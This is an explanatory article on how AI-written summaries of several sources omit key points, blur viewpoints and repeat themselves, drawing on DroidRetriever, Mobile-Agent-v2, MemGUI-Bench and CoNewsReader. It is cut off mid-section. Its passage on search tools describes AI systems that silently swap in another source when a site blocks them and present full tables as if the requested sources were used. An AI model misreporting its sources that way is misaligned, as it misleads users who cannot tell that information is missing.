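# Errors in AI-written summaries of several sources: omitted details, blurred viewpoints and repetition

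## How a summary of several sources is made and scored

Multi-document summarisation condenses several texts on one subject into a single shorter text. Researchers began to study it seriously in the mid-1990s. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, now do this work for the general public. For example, a search assistant may draw on a dozen web pages to answer a question, or a shop may summarise several hundred customer reviews in one paragraph above them.

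The summary usually reads well, which makes its faults easy to miss. The model may leave out a key point, meaning a single piece of information that a good summary for the task should contain. It may blur viewpoints, so that the reader cannot tell which author holds which view, or even that the authors disagree. It may also repeat itself. Below, "source" means any single input, such as a web page, an app screen, an article, a review or a citizen's contribution to a consultation.

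### What several sources add to the difficulty of one

Someone who summarises a single article has to judge what matters and put it briefly. The *Survey on Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024) notes that several articles bring more overlap, more contradiction and more complementary detail. *Some Reflections on the Task of Content Determination* (2007) pictures each document as a circle. The area where all the circles overlap holds what every document reports, and the outer parts hold what only one document contains. A summary can repeat itself because ten articles may state one fact in ten wordings, and it can omit a point that only one author makes because such a point is easy to mistake for a side issue. Sources also differ in how much detail they give. If one reviewer spends forty lines on a camera and another writes "camera fine", a single sentence has to represent both fairly.

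Sources that give opinions often disagree. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics gave openly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. A summary of such reviews has to make clear who said what, or at least that opinions split, which a summary of one author's text rarely has to do.

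### From the sources to the text

Summarizing several sources involves collecting them, extracting individual pieces of information, selecting which to keep, merging those that belong together, and writing the summary. A system may combine some of these five steps.

When a system answers a question from the web, it usually collects only the pages that a search ranks highest. Material outside that set never enters the analysis, and the system can't detect that it is missing, as Morrissey points out in *ReadingMachine* (2026). Strictly speaking, the summary hasn't omitted this material, because it was never in the sources, but the reader still misses it.

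For extraction, Morrissey's system cuts each document into pieces of about 3,500 characters. A language model then lists the claims in each piece that bear on the user's questions, using a sentence or two per claim. Omissions can start at this step if the model misses a claim. The model can also blur a reviewer's viewpoint, for example by recording "The battery lasted two days" without the words "in my test, with the screen dimmed". If it also drops the reviewer's name, later steps cannot restore the name unless the system has kept a link to the source.

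A summary has to leave out most of its source material, so an omission is a fault only when it drops a key point. A common rule of thumb treats whatever many sources repeat as important. In *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024), annotators traced the content of 100 professionally written news summaries, each based on about three articles, back to the matching passages. Of 1,332 pieces of information, 577 had only one matching passage. By that count, a system that kept only repeated information would have left out more than two-fifths of what the professionals included.

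Merging groups passages that mean the same thing. In Ernst and colleagues' material, it reduced an average of 22.6 passages per topic to about 13 distinct pieces of information. The summary will repeat a fact if two wordings of it stay separate, and will blend two different claims if they are grouped together. Aghaebe and colleagues argue that merging involves two decisions, what the sources collectively hold and how to word it. Most systems built on language models make both decisions while writing the summary, which tends to average out disagreement and let the majority's view crowd out the rest.

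The writing stage puts the pieces in order and joins them into sentences, and all three faults can recur here. Morrissey ran the system on 152 documents about industrial policy, from which it extracted 17,752 points. After each draft, a check compared the text with the points assigned to it and listed the missing ones for reinsertion. It listed between 14,008 and 15,657 points in each of five rounds. Those figures overstate the loss, because Morrissey set the check to err on the side of false alarms, and it also flagged points that the text had absorbed into a broader claim. Rewriting also removed about a third of the citations, most of which a separate repair step restored. Morrissey suspects that the claims mostly survived without their citations, but has not tested this. All of these results come from a single run.

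In the same system, repetition arises at this stage because the system writes each theme independently, and one point may belong to several themes. An optional last pass removes the repeats, but it may also remove points that had just been restored.

A chatbot asked to summarise ten pages does every step after collection at once and leaves no record of where a point was lost, so some research systems keep the steps separate. Crucible, which Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first drafts the questions that a report should answer. It then finds the passage in the retrieved pages that best answers each question, condenses it into a sentence, and joins the sentences together, each with exactly one citation.

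### Five ratios and one example

Suppose three reviews of a phone together contain eight key points: screen brightness, battery life, camera quality in dim light, price, charging time, weight, the loudspeaker, and how long the maker will supply software updates. A model summarizes the reviews in eight statements. Five each cover a different key point: screen, battery, camera, price and charging time. Four of these are correct, but the fifth gives the charging time as 40 minutes instead of the 70 given in the reviews. Two more statements repeat the verdicts on the screen and camera in other words. The last is about the maker's new headquarters, which one review mentions but which is irrelevant to buyers.

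| Measure | What it divides by what | Phone summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | key points that appear in the summary, right or wrong ÷ key points on the list | 5/8 |
| Accuracy | covered key points that are correct ÷ covered key points | 4/5 |
| Faithfulness | statements that the sources support ÷ all statements | 7/8 |
| Repetition | statements that repeat earlier ones ÷ all statements | 2/8 |
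| Irrelevant material | statements that the task did not call for ÷ all statements | 1/8 |

Coverage is the only one of the five measures that takes into account what a summary should contain. A summary consisting of one correct sentence about the price would therefore have perfect accuracy but a coverage of 1/8. Faithfulness is 7/8 because only the charging time lacks support; the sentence about the headquarters is useless but matches its source.

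Faithfulness is also different from truth. If a writer adds a correct explanation that no source contains, a check against the sources alone will count it as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in summaries of science papers for lay readers. The human-written summaries scored below the average of five models under a source-only check, but their scores recovered when the check used outside knowledge.

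The same study gives a reason to score each quality separately instead of giving one overall mark. Human raters used separate five-point scales to score summaries written by people and by models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues think that raters in earlier studies, who gave only an overall preference, treated fluency as a sign of good content.

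Coverage figures from different studies are hard to compare because the counting rules differ. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), from an annual series of shared tests for search systems, credits a key point only if the report states it correctly and the citation supports it. Under that rule, the phone summary, with its wrong charging time, would score at most 4/8. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) counts a key point once even if several sentences cover it and does not penalize extra material, so a longer report runs little risk of a lower score. Even so, the best systems in 2024 covered less than half of the key points.

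The list of key points is a matter of judgement. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) describes its entries as opinions of the person who writes it. Someone who thought weight and loudspeaker unimportant would list six points and give the same phone summary 5/6.

Counting by hand is slow, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores a summary given the sources or the key points. These scores need checking against people's because they can change for reasons unrelated to quality. When Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, pasted in the text of each summary twice, GPT-4's coverage score changed in about 70% of cases.

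### Two meanings of "redundancy"

Studies use the word "redundancy" for two different things. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2025), which describes a phone assistant, uses it for irrelevant points. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for content that recurs between paragraphs. In the phone summary, the sentence about the headquarters is redundant in the first sense, and the repeated verdicts on screen and camera are redundant in the second. The scales also run in opposite directions. A low figure is good in *DroidRetriever*, whereas *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* gives 4 out of 4 to a pair of paragraphs with no overlap.

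A text can contain little irrelevant material and still be very repetitive. Dietz and colleagues found that in reports from the basic version of Crucible, about 80% of the sentences contained a relevant key point, but only about 25% added new relevant information. Some measures cannot detect this repetition. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines conciseness as the share of sentences that match at least one key point. The phone summary would score 7/8 because its two repeats also match key points.

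Older measures of repetition count repeated wording. One formula in *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Local Coherence in Summarization* (2022) divides the number of distinct word sequences in a text by the total number of word sequences and subtracts the result from one. This score would barely reflect the repetition in "the screen is bright enough for sunlight" followed later by "outdoors, the display stays readable". An LLM judge can catch such paraphrases, and *Nomad* (2026), which reports the absence of repetition as "distinctness", explicitly counts a conclusion restated in other words as a repeat.

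Fan and colleagues have the judge score paragraphs in pairs, since judges that read a whole report at once often miss repetition, and then average the scores. On 120 reports, the judge's scores differed from the mean of three experts' scores by an average of 0.31 points. The team had tuned the judge's instructions on those same reports, so the agreement may be weaker on other reports. Averaging can also hide a single duplicate. If the last of ten paragraphs copied the first and the rest were distinct, only one of the 45 pairs would be repetitive, and the report would still get 3.9 out of 4. *Nomad* therefore also uses the spread of the pair scores to distinguish a single duplicate from repetition throughout the report.

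### A point covered and a disagreement lost

In a variation of the phone example, one reviewer got two full days out of the battery, another had to recharge by mid-afternoon, and the third did not test it. The summary calls battery life "acceptable", although neither reviewer who tested it said anything like that. Coverage stays at 5/8 because battery life is on the list and appears in the summary, so coverage alone cannot detect blurring.

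Accuracy may not reveal this error. A strict scorer marks the statement wrong, which lowers accuracy to 3/5, but a lenient one accepts it as a fair average. Even the strict score doesn't distinguish this error from an ordinary mistake over a number. It is safer to list the two verdicts as separate key points, much as Huang and colleagues do for news articles. The list then has nine entries, and coverage drops to 4/9 because "acceptable" matches neither verdict.

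Automatic scores that compare a summary with its sources as a whole are a poor guide to these errors. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) invented a debate about office spending in which John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words. The faithful summary scored 0.79. One that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72 and one that left out Ringo scored 0.71, but a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62.

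Their remedy is to score each speaker separately. A language model uses only the summary to reconstruct what each person said, and BERTScore compares each reconstruction with that person's own words. The faithful summary then scored 0.77, while the swapped version fell to 0.50 and the one without Ringo to 0.51, both now below the paraphrase at 0.56. The gap between an honest rewording and a reversal is still small, and the test was a toy debate of three sentences. The method also needs names, because nobody can reconstruct what either reviewer wrote from "battery life is acceptable".

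## A phone assistant that reports from several apps

Much of what people look up on a phone is inside apps that a web search cannot reach. Delivery prices depend on the address, shop discounts depend on the customer's membership, and past taxi rides appear only after login. DroidRetriever, a research prototype from Xi'an Jiaotong University, opens such apps, captures their screens and writes a report. Its makers, Bian and colleagues, presented it in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Some products now also operate apps for the user. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes one such feature, which so far works only in English.

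DroidRetriever is a useful first case because its makers tested how it writes the report separately from how it finds the screens, so we can see roughly how many key points are lost at each stage.

### From a request to a report

Suppose a user asks which of two delivery apps is better for ordering a Big Mac. A language model first splits the request by app, using the apps the user named or, if the user named none, up to three suitable ones on the phone. It then splits the work by search term, with a maximum of three. Finally, it sets how many pages to open for each search. In "focused" mode, the system opens a single detail page, such as one restaurant's menu. In "list-view" mode, it stops at the list of results, which is enough for comparing flights. In "multi-page" mode, it opens one result after another, up to a limit the user sets.

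These choices limit what the report can contain before the system writes it. In list-view mode, the system doesn't open any of the results, so the report can't include facts that appear only on a detail page.

A second model does the tapping and typing, and a third checks whether the right screen has appeared. The user can watch and take over at any time. At the target screen, the system scrolls down four times, about two-thirds of a screen each time, and joins the screenshots into one long image covering a little under four screens of content. Bian and colleagues defend the cut-off by citing interface design research, according to which key content usually appears within the first two screens. This seems reasonable for a product page, but it is harder to defend for a privacy policy, another use they suggest, because the clause that matters may be on the tenth screen.

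A fourth language model writes the report from text descriptions of the captured screens, without access to the images. Small vision programs locate the elements on each screen, read the text and name the icons, and the system turns their output into these descriptions. The model receives the descriptions of all the screens together. It writes a table for comparisons and a narrative summary for most other tasks. Its instructions require it to cite the screen number and the original words for each key point.

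The sample sentence those instructions give for summaries of articles could encourage blurred viewpoints. It says that "some users" were dissatisfied with a song, but cites only one comment, the phrase "not good" from one screen. A model that copied this pattern would present one person's opinion as a group's, although Bian and colleagues did not test whether their model did this.

### The same screenshots for people and system

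Study 1 gave 16 people and the report-writing part of DroidRetriever the same screenshots for 13 tasks, so it did not test navigation. Some tasks required a list, such as the services allowed to take automatic payments from an Alipay account. Others required comparing two phones, doing a calculation, or explaining the nutrients in a baby formula. Participants could copy text from the screens and use calculators, translators and search engines, but not language models.

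Each task came with a fixed list of key points, called "scoring points" in the paper. The lists contain 108 points in total but vary greatly in length. A task about afternoon trains has 20 points, while one that involves adding up phone credit and working out the monthly average has two. Because the published scores are averages over tasks, missing one point about phone credit lowers the published score as much as missing ten about trains.

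DroidRetriever covered more of the key points than the participants did (p = .0096, meaning that if the two were really equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such studies). Accuracy was similar. In an earlier draft of the paper, based on ten participants, the system covered 0.99 of the key points and the participants 0.78, while accuracy was 0.87 for the system and 0.93 for the participants.

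In the draft, people left out key points mainly when comparing prices and deals for a Xiaomi phone in two shops and when explaining the baby formula, two tasks with dense or technical screens. They made factual mistakes when they had to translate a post, calculate the phone credit or find the films that appeared in several rankings. The system made its mistakes in the long list of Alipay services and in the phone credit.

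This seems to contradict *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, in which human-written summaries were more informative than those of much newer models. The difference may come from who wrote the summaries and why. Bian and colleagues observed that their participants often skimmed a screen, pasted a large block of text into the report and then struggled to tidy it up. Copying out 16 service names is dull, and people paid by the hour in a laboratory have little reason to be thorough. The study therefore shows that the system misses less than an ordinary user in a hurry, which is an easier comparison than a careful professional.

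In the draft, the system also has a higher "redundancy" than the participants, 0.10 against 0.03. In the paper, that word covers only irrelevant points, so Study 1 does not measure repetition.

Participants also rated their own notes and the system's report on accuracy, coverage and readability. Of the 208 pairs of ratings, 110 favoured the system, 77 were equal and 21 favoured the manual notes. In the draft, the most common reason people gave for rating their own work lower was that they had left out something the task required. These ratings are weaker evidence than the coverage scores because every participant knew which report was their own, and because the 208 pairs came from only 16 people and so are not independent.

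### When the assistant has to find the screens

Study 2 tested the whole system with 22 people and 22 tasks, of which 14 needed one app and 8 needed several. Bian and colleagues compared DroidRetriever with manual work, two AI search engines, Claude Computer Use and Mobile-Agent-v2, a phone agent from 2024. Claude Computer Use lets Anthropic's Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In this study it ran on Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model that newer ones have long overtaken. DroidRetriever produced better reports than the other tools, and participants trusted it more.

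The comparison with the search engines mixes two things, access and summarising. At least nine of the 22 tasks ask for something that exists only on the user's phone or behind a login:

- the permissions granted to an app
- songs saved in a music app
- meetings that a colleague scheduled
- tuition fees owed
- last month's spending on rides
- a monitor in one shopping cart
- a memory module in another shopping cart
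- the latest message in two email accounts
- liked playlists on three music services

A search engine fails such a task because it doesn't have the right pages to summarise. Its low coverage is a real problem for the user, but it doesn't measure how many key points the model would omit if it had those pages. This objection applies much less to Claude and Mobile-Agent-v2, which can operate the apps.

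Bian and colleagues name four barriers that search tools meet on the open web, including these three. The tools lack the user's context, such as the location that sets a delivery price. They cannot carry out the longer interactions that some data require, such as choosing options before a price appears. They also miss text that a person would see on many modern pages, because a browser has to run JavaScript to assemble those pages.

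The fourth barrier is the most troublesome for the reader of a summary. When a site blocks the tool, the tool may use another source without mentioning the switch, and the replacement may not agree with the original. A user might ask for the prices on two named platforms and receive a table with both columns full. If the second column came from an old article about the platform, the table still covers every key point on the list. The user has no reason to suspect that one of the requested sources is missing, so an empty cell would have been more helpful. One participant in the later interviews, P13, complained that some answers from language models were incomplete and did not come from the sources requested.

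DroidRetriever also omits details when it has to find the screens itself. The earlier draft of the paper reports a smaller version of the test, with 16 people and 16 tasks. Working alone, the system reached the final screen in 75% of tasks and covered 74% of the key points, slightly less than the 78% covered by people working by hand. When people stepped in as needed, which they did in 48% of tasks, coverage rose to 90%. The draft uses the 90% figure to claim that the system extracts 15.4% more useful information than manual work, so some of that gain came from human corrections.

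The fall from 0.99 in the draft's first study to 0.74 suggests that navigation is the main source of loss. The report omits points when the system misses the right screen and includes irrelevant material when it captures a wrong one. The tasks in the second test were also harder, so navigation cannot explain the whole difference.

Claude's reports missed key points partly because it tended to stop after the first app or page in tasks that involved several. The scoring list for the Big Mac question has ten points, covering price, sales volume, delivery time, rating and offers on two platforms, so an agent that visits only one platform can cover about half of them at best. One participant also noticed that Claude did not scroll on result pages, so it missed anything below the first screen.

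Another cause was how Claude stored what it had seen. It kept the whole text of the session but only the last three screenshots. The text mixed findings with notes about taps and menus, and Claude often failed to retrieve a detail from an earlier page unless it was near the end of the conversation. Notes about navigation also appeared in the reports as false information. DroidRetriever avoids this by giving the writing model only the descriptions of the target screens. In the draft's comparison, DroidRetriever used about 13,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, compared with nearly 190,000 for Claude.

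### When the memory is already a summary

*Mobile-Agent-v2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) condenses long histories as it works. It divides the work among three agents because a single agent handled long sequences of mixed screenshots and text poorly. A planning agent, which receives no screenshots, keeps a short written account of progress. A decision agent uses the current screen to choose the next action. A reflection agent compares the screens before and after each action to catch mistakes.

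The decision agent cannot look back at earlier screens, so it writes anything relevant into a "memory unit" to carry facts from one app to the next. At each update, it produces a new memory from the task, the old memory and the current screen.

A key point can be lost when the decision agent takes notes. In an invented example, a user wants to compare a phone's price in two shops. The first shop charges 5,999 yuan, less 300 for trading in an old phone and 50 for members. The agent records only "first shop: about 5,650 yuan", so the trade-in offer and the member discount are missing from its memory when it reaches the second shop. The final report may include everything in the memory and still omit these two points, which the user needed. If the agent later rewrites its note as "first shop is cheaper", the price is lost as well.

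Such an omission happens before anyone asks for a summary, so better instructions to the final writer cannot fix it. It would show up only if the report were compared with the original screens, not with the agent's memory.

More recent tests show that the loss can be severe. In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 phone agents 128 tasks in 26 apps. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) calls this the broadest direct evaluation of memory in mobile agents. In one task, the agent has to find details of an apartment in one app, look up a company's address in another, work out the commute in a third and record the analysis in a fourth. The benchmark's retention rate is the share of the required pieces of information that the agent correctly recalls and uses. It resembles coverage, except that a wrong detail gets no credit.

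Mobile-Agent-v2 had a retention rate of zero and completed none of the 100 multi-app tasks, even with three attempts at each. Agents of its type ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the test, a much stronger model than the GPT-4 used in the original paper, so an old model is unlikely to fully explain these results.

The fault may not lie with every form of condensed memory, however. M3A, an agent that *MemGUI-Bench* places in the same class of memory design, retained 39.3% of the required information. On a sample of 40 tasks, removing its memory component cut retention from 35.1% to zero, so a condensed memory can be much better than none. Keeping the full history of the session improved M3A further, raising its first-attempt success rate across all 128 tasks from 32.8% to 51.6%.

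That result is hard to reconcile with the account of Claude, whose trouble was attributed partly to its long history. The two agents used different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once. Claude also had access to only its latest three screenshots, so its "complete" history included older screens only as Claude had described them in writing. Neither study varied these factors separately.

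In *MemGUI-Agent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the history short without losing the facts. They note that prices, identifiers and copied text may otherwise be diluted, paraphrased, truncated or forgotten. Their agent condenses its record of past actions but stores facts from the screen separately. Each entry has a label, a short description and the complete content, so the memory holds the actual price rather than a phrase such as "the value seen earlier". The agent can add, change or delete entries as it works.

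| Agent on the 128 tasks | Required information retained | Tasks completed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| M3A | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Large Qwen3-VL model, usual history | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Same model, facts stored in full | 46.8% | 37.5% |
| Small Qwen3-VL model, usual history | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| Same model, trained to store facts in full | 30.2% | 23.4% |

Storing the facts in full helped the large model without any extra training. Smaller models did worse when given only the new instructions. On the sample of 40 tasks, the small model's first-attempt success rate fell from 12.5% to 7.5%. It improved only after training on 2,956 successful examples, in which a larger model showed when to save a fact and when to condense. Deciding what to store seems to be a separate skill, much like selecting key points for a summary.

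Even the best agent in the table failed to recall and use more than half of what it needed. The figures are also imprecise because a language model judged the runs. When *MemGUI-Bench* checked that judge against human experts, about 82% of the runs it marked as successes were genuine successes, and it identified 80% of the genuine ones. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, though judging errors are less likely to explain a score of zero on 100 tasks. The team behind the new memory also built the test.

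These tests did not include DroidRetriever. Its design avoids this loss because it stores a long image of each target screen and writes its report only at the end. The report can still omit a point if the vision programs miss it when converting the image into text, or if it was below the fourth scroll.

### What users noticed

For Study 3, Bian and colleagues interviewed 13 people about their experience with the system and how it compared with the other tools. The interviews covered the reports, trust, control and privacy. They show which faults users notice, but the sample is too small to estimate how often faults occur.

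Some participants said that DroidRetriever's reports were more complete than those of the other tools, but they also found gaps in its shopping reports. P7 thought it could miss hidden deals, and P9 found that it did not fully account for members' discounts. Such details can determine which shop is cheaper. When participants noticed an omission, 12 of the 13 preferred to search by hand or to find the missing source and give it to the assistant, while the other kept asking the assistant to improve its answer. The 12 may have thought that a second attempt from the same material would not recover the missing detail, which is a sensible guess if the agent never captured the screen. Participants also valued access to the original screens, and some thought that more sources would reduce bias.

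These remarks all concern omissions that people noticed. A user who has never opened the second app cannot know that the report left out its best offer, so interviews probably understate the problem.

P4 and P13 complained that unnecessary content slowed their reading, especially in the AI search engines' output. Six participants said they had learned to skip repeated passages. They attributed the repetition to poorly chosen result pages, an incomplete understanding of what the user wanted, and too little filtering of the results.

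These causes may not all produce repetition. The interviewers asked about "irrelevant or secondary information", participants mentioned repeated content, and the paper classes both as redundancy. A poor choice of pages could well cause repetition, for example if an assistant opens three posts that copy the same press release. Misunderstanding the user's intent would more likely add irrelevant material. The scores in Studies 1 and 2 count only irrelevant points, so the explanations remain the participants' impressions.

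There is even less evidence on blurred viewpoints. Only one of the 13 participants, P7, warned that agents "may blur differences among authors' viewpoints" when they combine content. This low count doesn't show that the problem is rare, because none of the 11 prepared interview questions was about whether a report kept different authors' views separate. The closest was about objectivity. In the draft's smaller study, some of the seven participants worried that a search engine's report might overlook minority opinions.

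The scores could not have picked up the fault either. One task in Study 2 is to summarize reviews of the video game *Black Myth* on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The scoring list requires three main points that reasonably reflect what the assistant found. A report could take all three from enthusiastic reviewers, or blend enthusiastic and disappointed reviews together, and still achieve full coverage. Another task, on how fans feel about the prospect of more *Mission: Impossible* films, requires three points of opinion from each of at least two platforms. This ensures that the report covers more than one platform, but it could still merge the views of fans who disagree on the same platform without lowering its score.

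## Keeping the original screens beside the summary

DroidRetriever keeps the screenshots behind each report, and the reader can tap a statement to see the part of the screen that supports it. This helps someone who doubts a price or a rating. It helps less when the report omits a key point, because there is no link to tap.

### From a stored screen to a highlighted link

The system saves every screenshot in a database under its own number, including those the user takes by pressing a button. Bian and colleagues describe a user who wants the earliest pickup time at the nearest branch of a cookie shop. The report gives five minutes via Uber Eats, and tapping the link opens the screenshot with the pickup time and the shop's address highlighted.

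The model cites the screen number and the original words but not their position, so a separate step finds them in the image. The system first cuts the long screenshot into pieces one screen high, the format its vision program was trained on. It locates the text and buttons in each piece and works out where they sit in the full image. It then compares the report's text with these elements and picks the most similar one if the similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 means identical text. It highlights that element and puts the link in the report.

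Some tolerance is necessary because the model may tidy up the wording and the text recognition may misread a character, but tolerance also lets errors through. On one common measure, the share of characters that agree, "5,699 yuan" and "5,999 yuan" have a similarity of 0.9, so a report with the wrong price can still link to the right one. A link doesn't show that a statement is correct, but a reader who opens it will see the true price. One participant in Study 1 said the original screenshot made it quick to find the information even when the report was wrong.

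Links can also expose one kind of blurring. In the sample sentence about the song, a reader who follows the link behind "some users" finds a single comment and can see that the plural was an exaggeration. But if the report leaves out the people who liked the song, the link won't lead to them.

### What the reader can recover

A person looking at the stored image has more information than the model that wrote the report, because the image still shows words that the vision programs missed. It also shows a discount that the model received but left out. P3, one of the 13 people interviewed in Study 3, said, "Even if the report omits details, I can still view the original screens."

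This does not make the report more complete, because the system matches and highlights only what the model has already written. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes an automatic test for omissions, points out that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to verify. If the phone summary from the first section had links, they would lead to the screen, battery, camera, price and charging time, but not to the weight, the loudspeaker or the software updates.

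A reader who opens the price link might notice the weight if it is printed next to the price. If the report never cites the screen with the missing point, nothing prompts the reader to check that screen. They have to find it on the progress dashboard, where each saved screen has a green border, and read it there.

The stored original may also be incomplete, because the capture stops after about 3.7 screens. Someone who searches the image of a long privacy policy for a data-sharing clause and doesn't find one could wrongly conclude that the policy has no such clause. A visible mark where the capture stopped would reduce this risk.

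The interviews suggest that people would use the screens in different ways. Six of the 13 wanted to read the report first and keep the screens as a backup, while others wanted to go straight to the screens. P7 based decisions on references they could inspect directly and treated the summary as an aid.

For the 12 participants who preferred to search by hand or supply a source after an omission, searching could include rereading the stored screens, but the paper does not separate the two. Supplying a source gives the model new material for the report, which a link cannot do. In DroidRetriever, the user can do this during a task by taking over the phone, opening the missing page and saving it to the database.

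None of the three studies compared DroidRetriever with a version that lacked the screens, so their separate effect is unknown. In Study 2's multi-app tasks, participants rated how well they grasped the necessary information at 4.8 out of 5 with the system and 3.8 when working by hand. Bian and colleagues attribute the higher rating to a process that is visible and easy to trace. Coverage did not differ significantly, so participants felt surer of reports that were not measurably more complete. The screens, the dashboard and the saved effort could each explain that feeling. A direct test would give two groups the same reports with known omissions, let only one group open the screens, and count how many omissions each group found.

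### How often readers open the sources

Stored screens can help only the readers who look at them, and Bian and colleagues don't report how often participants tapped a link. The best figures on how often people open a summary's sources come from web search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Google produced an AI summary for 18% of their 68,879 different searches, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

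The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Pew counted clicks on only the first three cited links and reran the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, also give readers no reason to check. Still, even a figure several times higher would mean that readers rarely open the sources.

People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gap remained after they adjusted for query type and each person's habits. They caution that browsing records alone cannot show that the summaries caused the gap.

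A later experiment, Agarwal (2026), gives stronger evidence of cause because it used a browser extension to randomly assign people to Google with or without AI summaries. When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. According to an account in ProMarket, more than 1,000 people installed the extension in early 2026, and the researchers followed them for two weeks. For many searches, the summary replaces the original pages. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries.

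People seldom open the sources even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The group was small, and the systems date from mid-2025.

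On every system, the students hovered more often than they clicked. If people prefer a quick preview to leaving the page, they may open a highlighted screenshot more readily than a link to a website. That would favour DroidRetriever's design, but it is a guess.

These studies recorded clicks and hovers, not what readers noticed, so they cannot show whether checking uncovers omissions. The closest evidence is a medical study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Physicians reviewed texts with planted errors and caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. People who review texts as part of their job may be no worse at spotting omissions than mistakes, but someone casually comparing phone prices is unlikely to read as carefully.

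### Ways into the sources that bypass the summary

If a summary's links lead only to points it covers, readers need another way to find what it omitted. Orca, an experimental web browser, keeps the original pages open side by side on a large canvas and puts AI summaries in a side panel. The user can also ask one question about many pages at once, such as whether each hotel has a pool. The browser displays each answer over its page and highlights the passage it came from. The answers can include a point that the summary omitted, but only if the user thinks to ask about it.

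*Orca* (Jiang and Xia, 2026) tested its browser with eight people and no control condition. One participant, who had previously worried that ChatGPT might "miss certain information", said they might not use the summaries at all when they had the actual websites at hand. Two others relied more on the summaries and on chatting with the AI. By the end of the hour-long session, participants had an average of 37 pages on the canvas. Few people would read that many pages in full, so keeping the originals in view doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

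CoNewsReader combines both approaches for news posts on social media, where the sources are the post and the comments under it. A language model first sorts the comments by type, then condenses the post and the comments that add information into a list of main points. It then decides which comments belong to each point. Clicking on a point shows those comments, so a reader can check how many people support it and whether they really agree. DroidRetriever links to particular words on a screen, which works better for checking a price than for checking a merged opinion.

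In CoNewsReader, the model links comments to the summary's points after writing them, and these links can be wrong. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoNewsReader*, had two experienced readers rate the results for 16 posts. The match between points and linked comments scored 3.6 out of 5, and the completeness of the points scored about the same. An informative comment may also be sorted into the wrong category and never reach the summary, because the team accepted a sorting step once it was right at least 75% of the time on a small test set.

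Readers can still find a comment lost in this way, because CoNewsReader keeps the full comment section and lets them filter it by type or attitude (positive, neutral or negative). Someone who suspects the main points favour one side can select the negative comments. This works even if the summary omits those comments, provided the model has labelled them correctly.

In the main study, 24 students read two posts with CoNewsReader and two with a plain interface that showed the same posts and comments. They had eight minutes to read each post and four to write what they understood and their critical thoughts, without looking back. Two researchers scored these responses without knowing which tool the student had used for each.

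| Average score | CoNewsReader | Plain interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the news (out of 5) | 3.44 | 2.81 |
| Range of topics and perspectives in the student's text (out of 5) | 3.48 | 2.94 |
| Student's own confidence (out of 7) | 5.08 | 4.17 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in reading time was not. The plain interface lacked CoNewsReader's summary, filters and generated critical questions, so the study can't show how much the links contributed. The students' wider range of perspectives also doesn't show that the summary preserved every view in the comments, since the students could have picked up ideas from the filters or questions.

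In interviews with eight other people, who seldom read comments, three said they occasionally sensed that the generated text did not quite match its sources. They could follow the links back to the comments and judge for themselves, but the mismatches they noticed were in points the summary did contain. The filters seem more useful for finding views the summary left out. Two further participants, who used the tool without a set task, often went from a main point to its comments to verify it, but they used the attitude filter to compare opposing positions and find minority opinions that a list ranked by popularity would have buried.

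## Ten news articles on one event

DiverseSumm, a collection of news stories that Huang and colleagues posted in 2023, tests whether a summary includes opposing views, which the scoring lists in DroidRetriever's tests did not require. It has 245 stories with ten articles each, and its key points are the different answers that the articles give to the same question. One story covers insulin price cuts in the United States, and the question is what insulin prices mean for the wider healthcare system. One answer is that a legal cap would bring relief to millions of Americans, and another is that nothing guarantees companies will keep putting people before profits.

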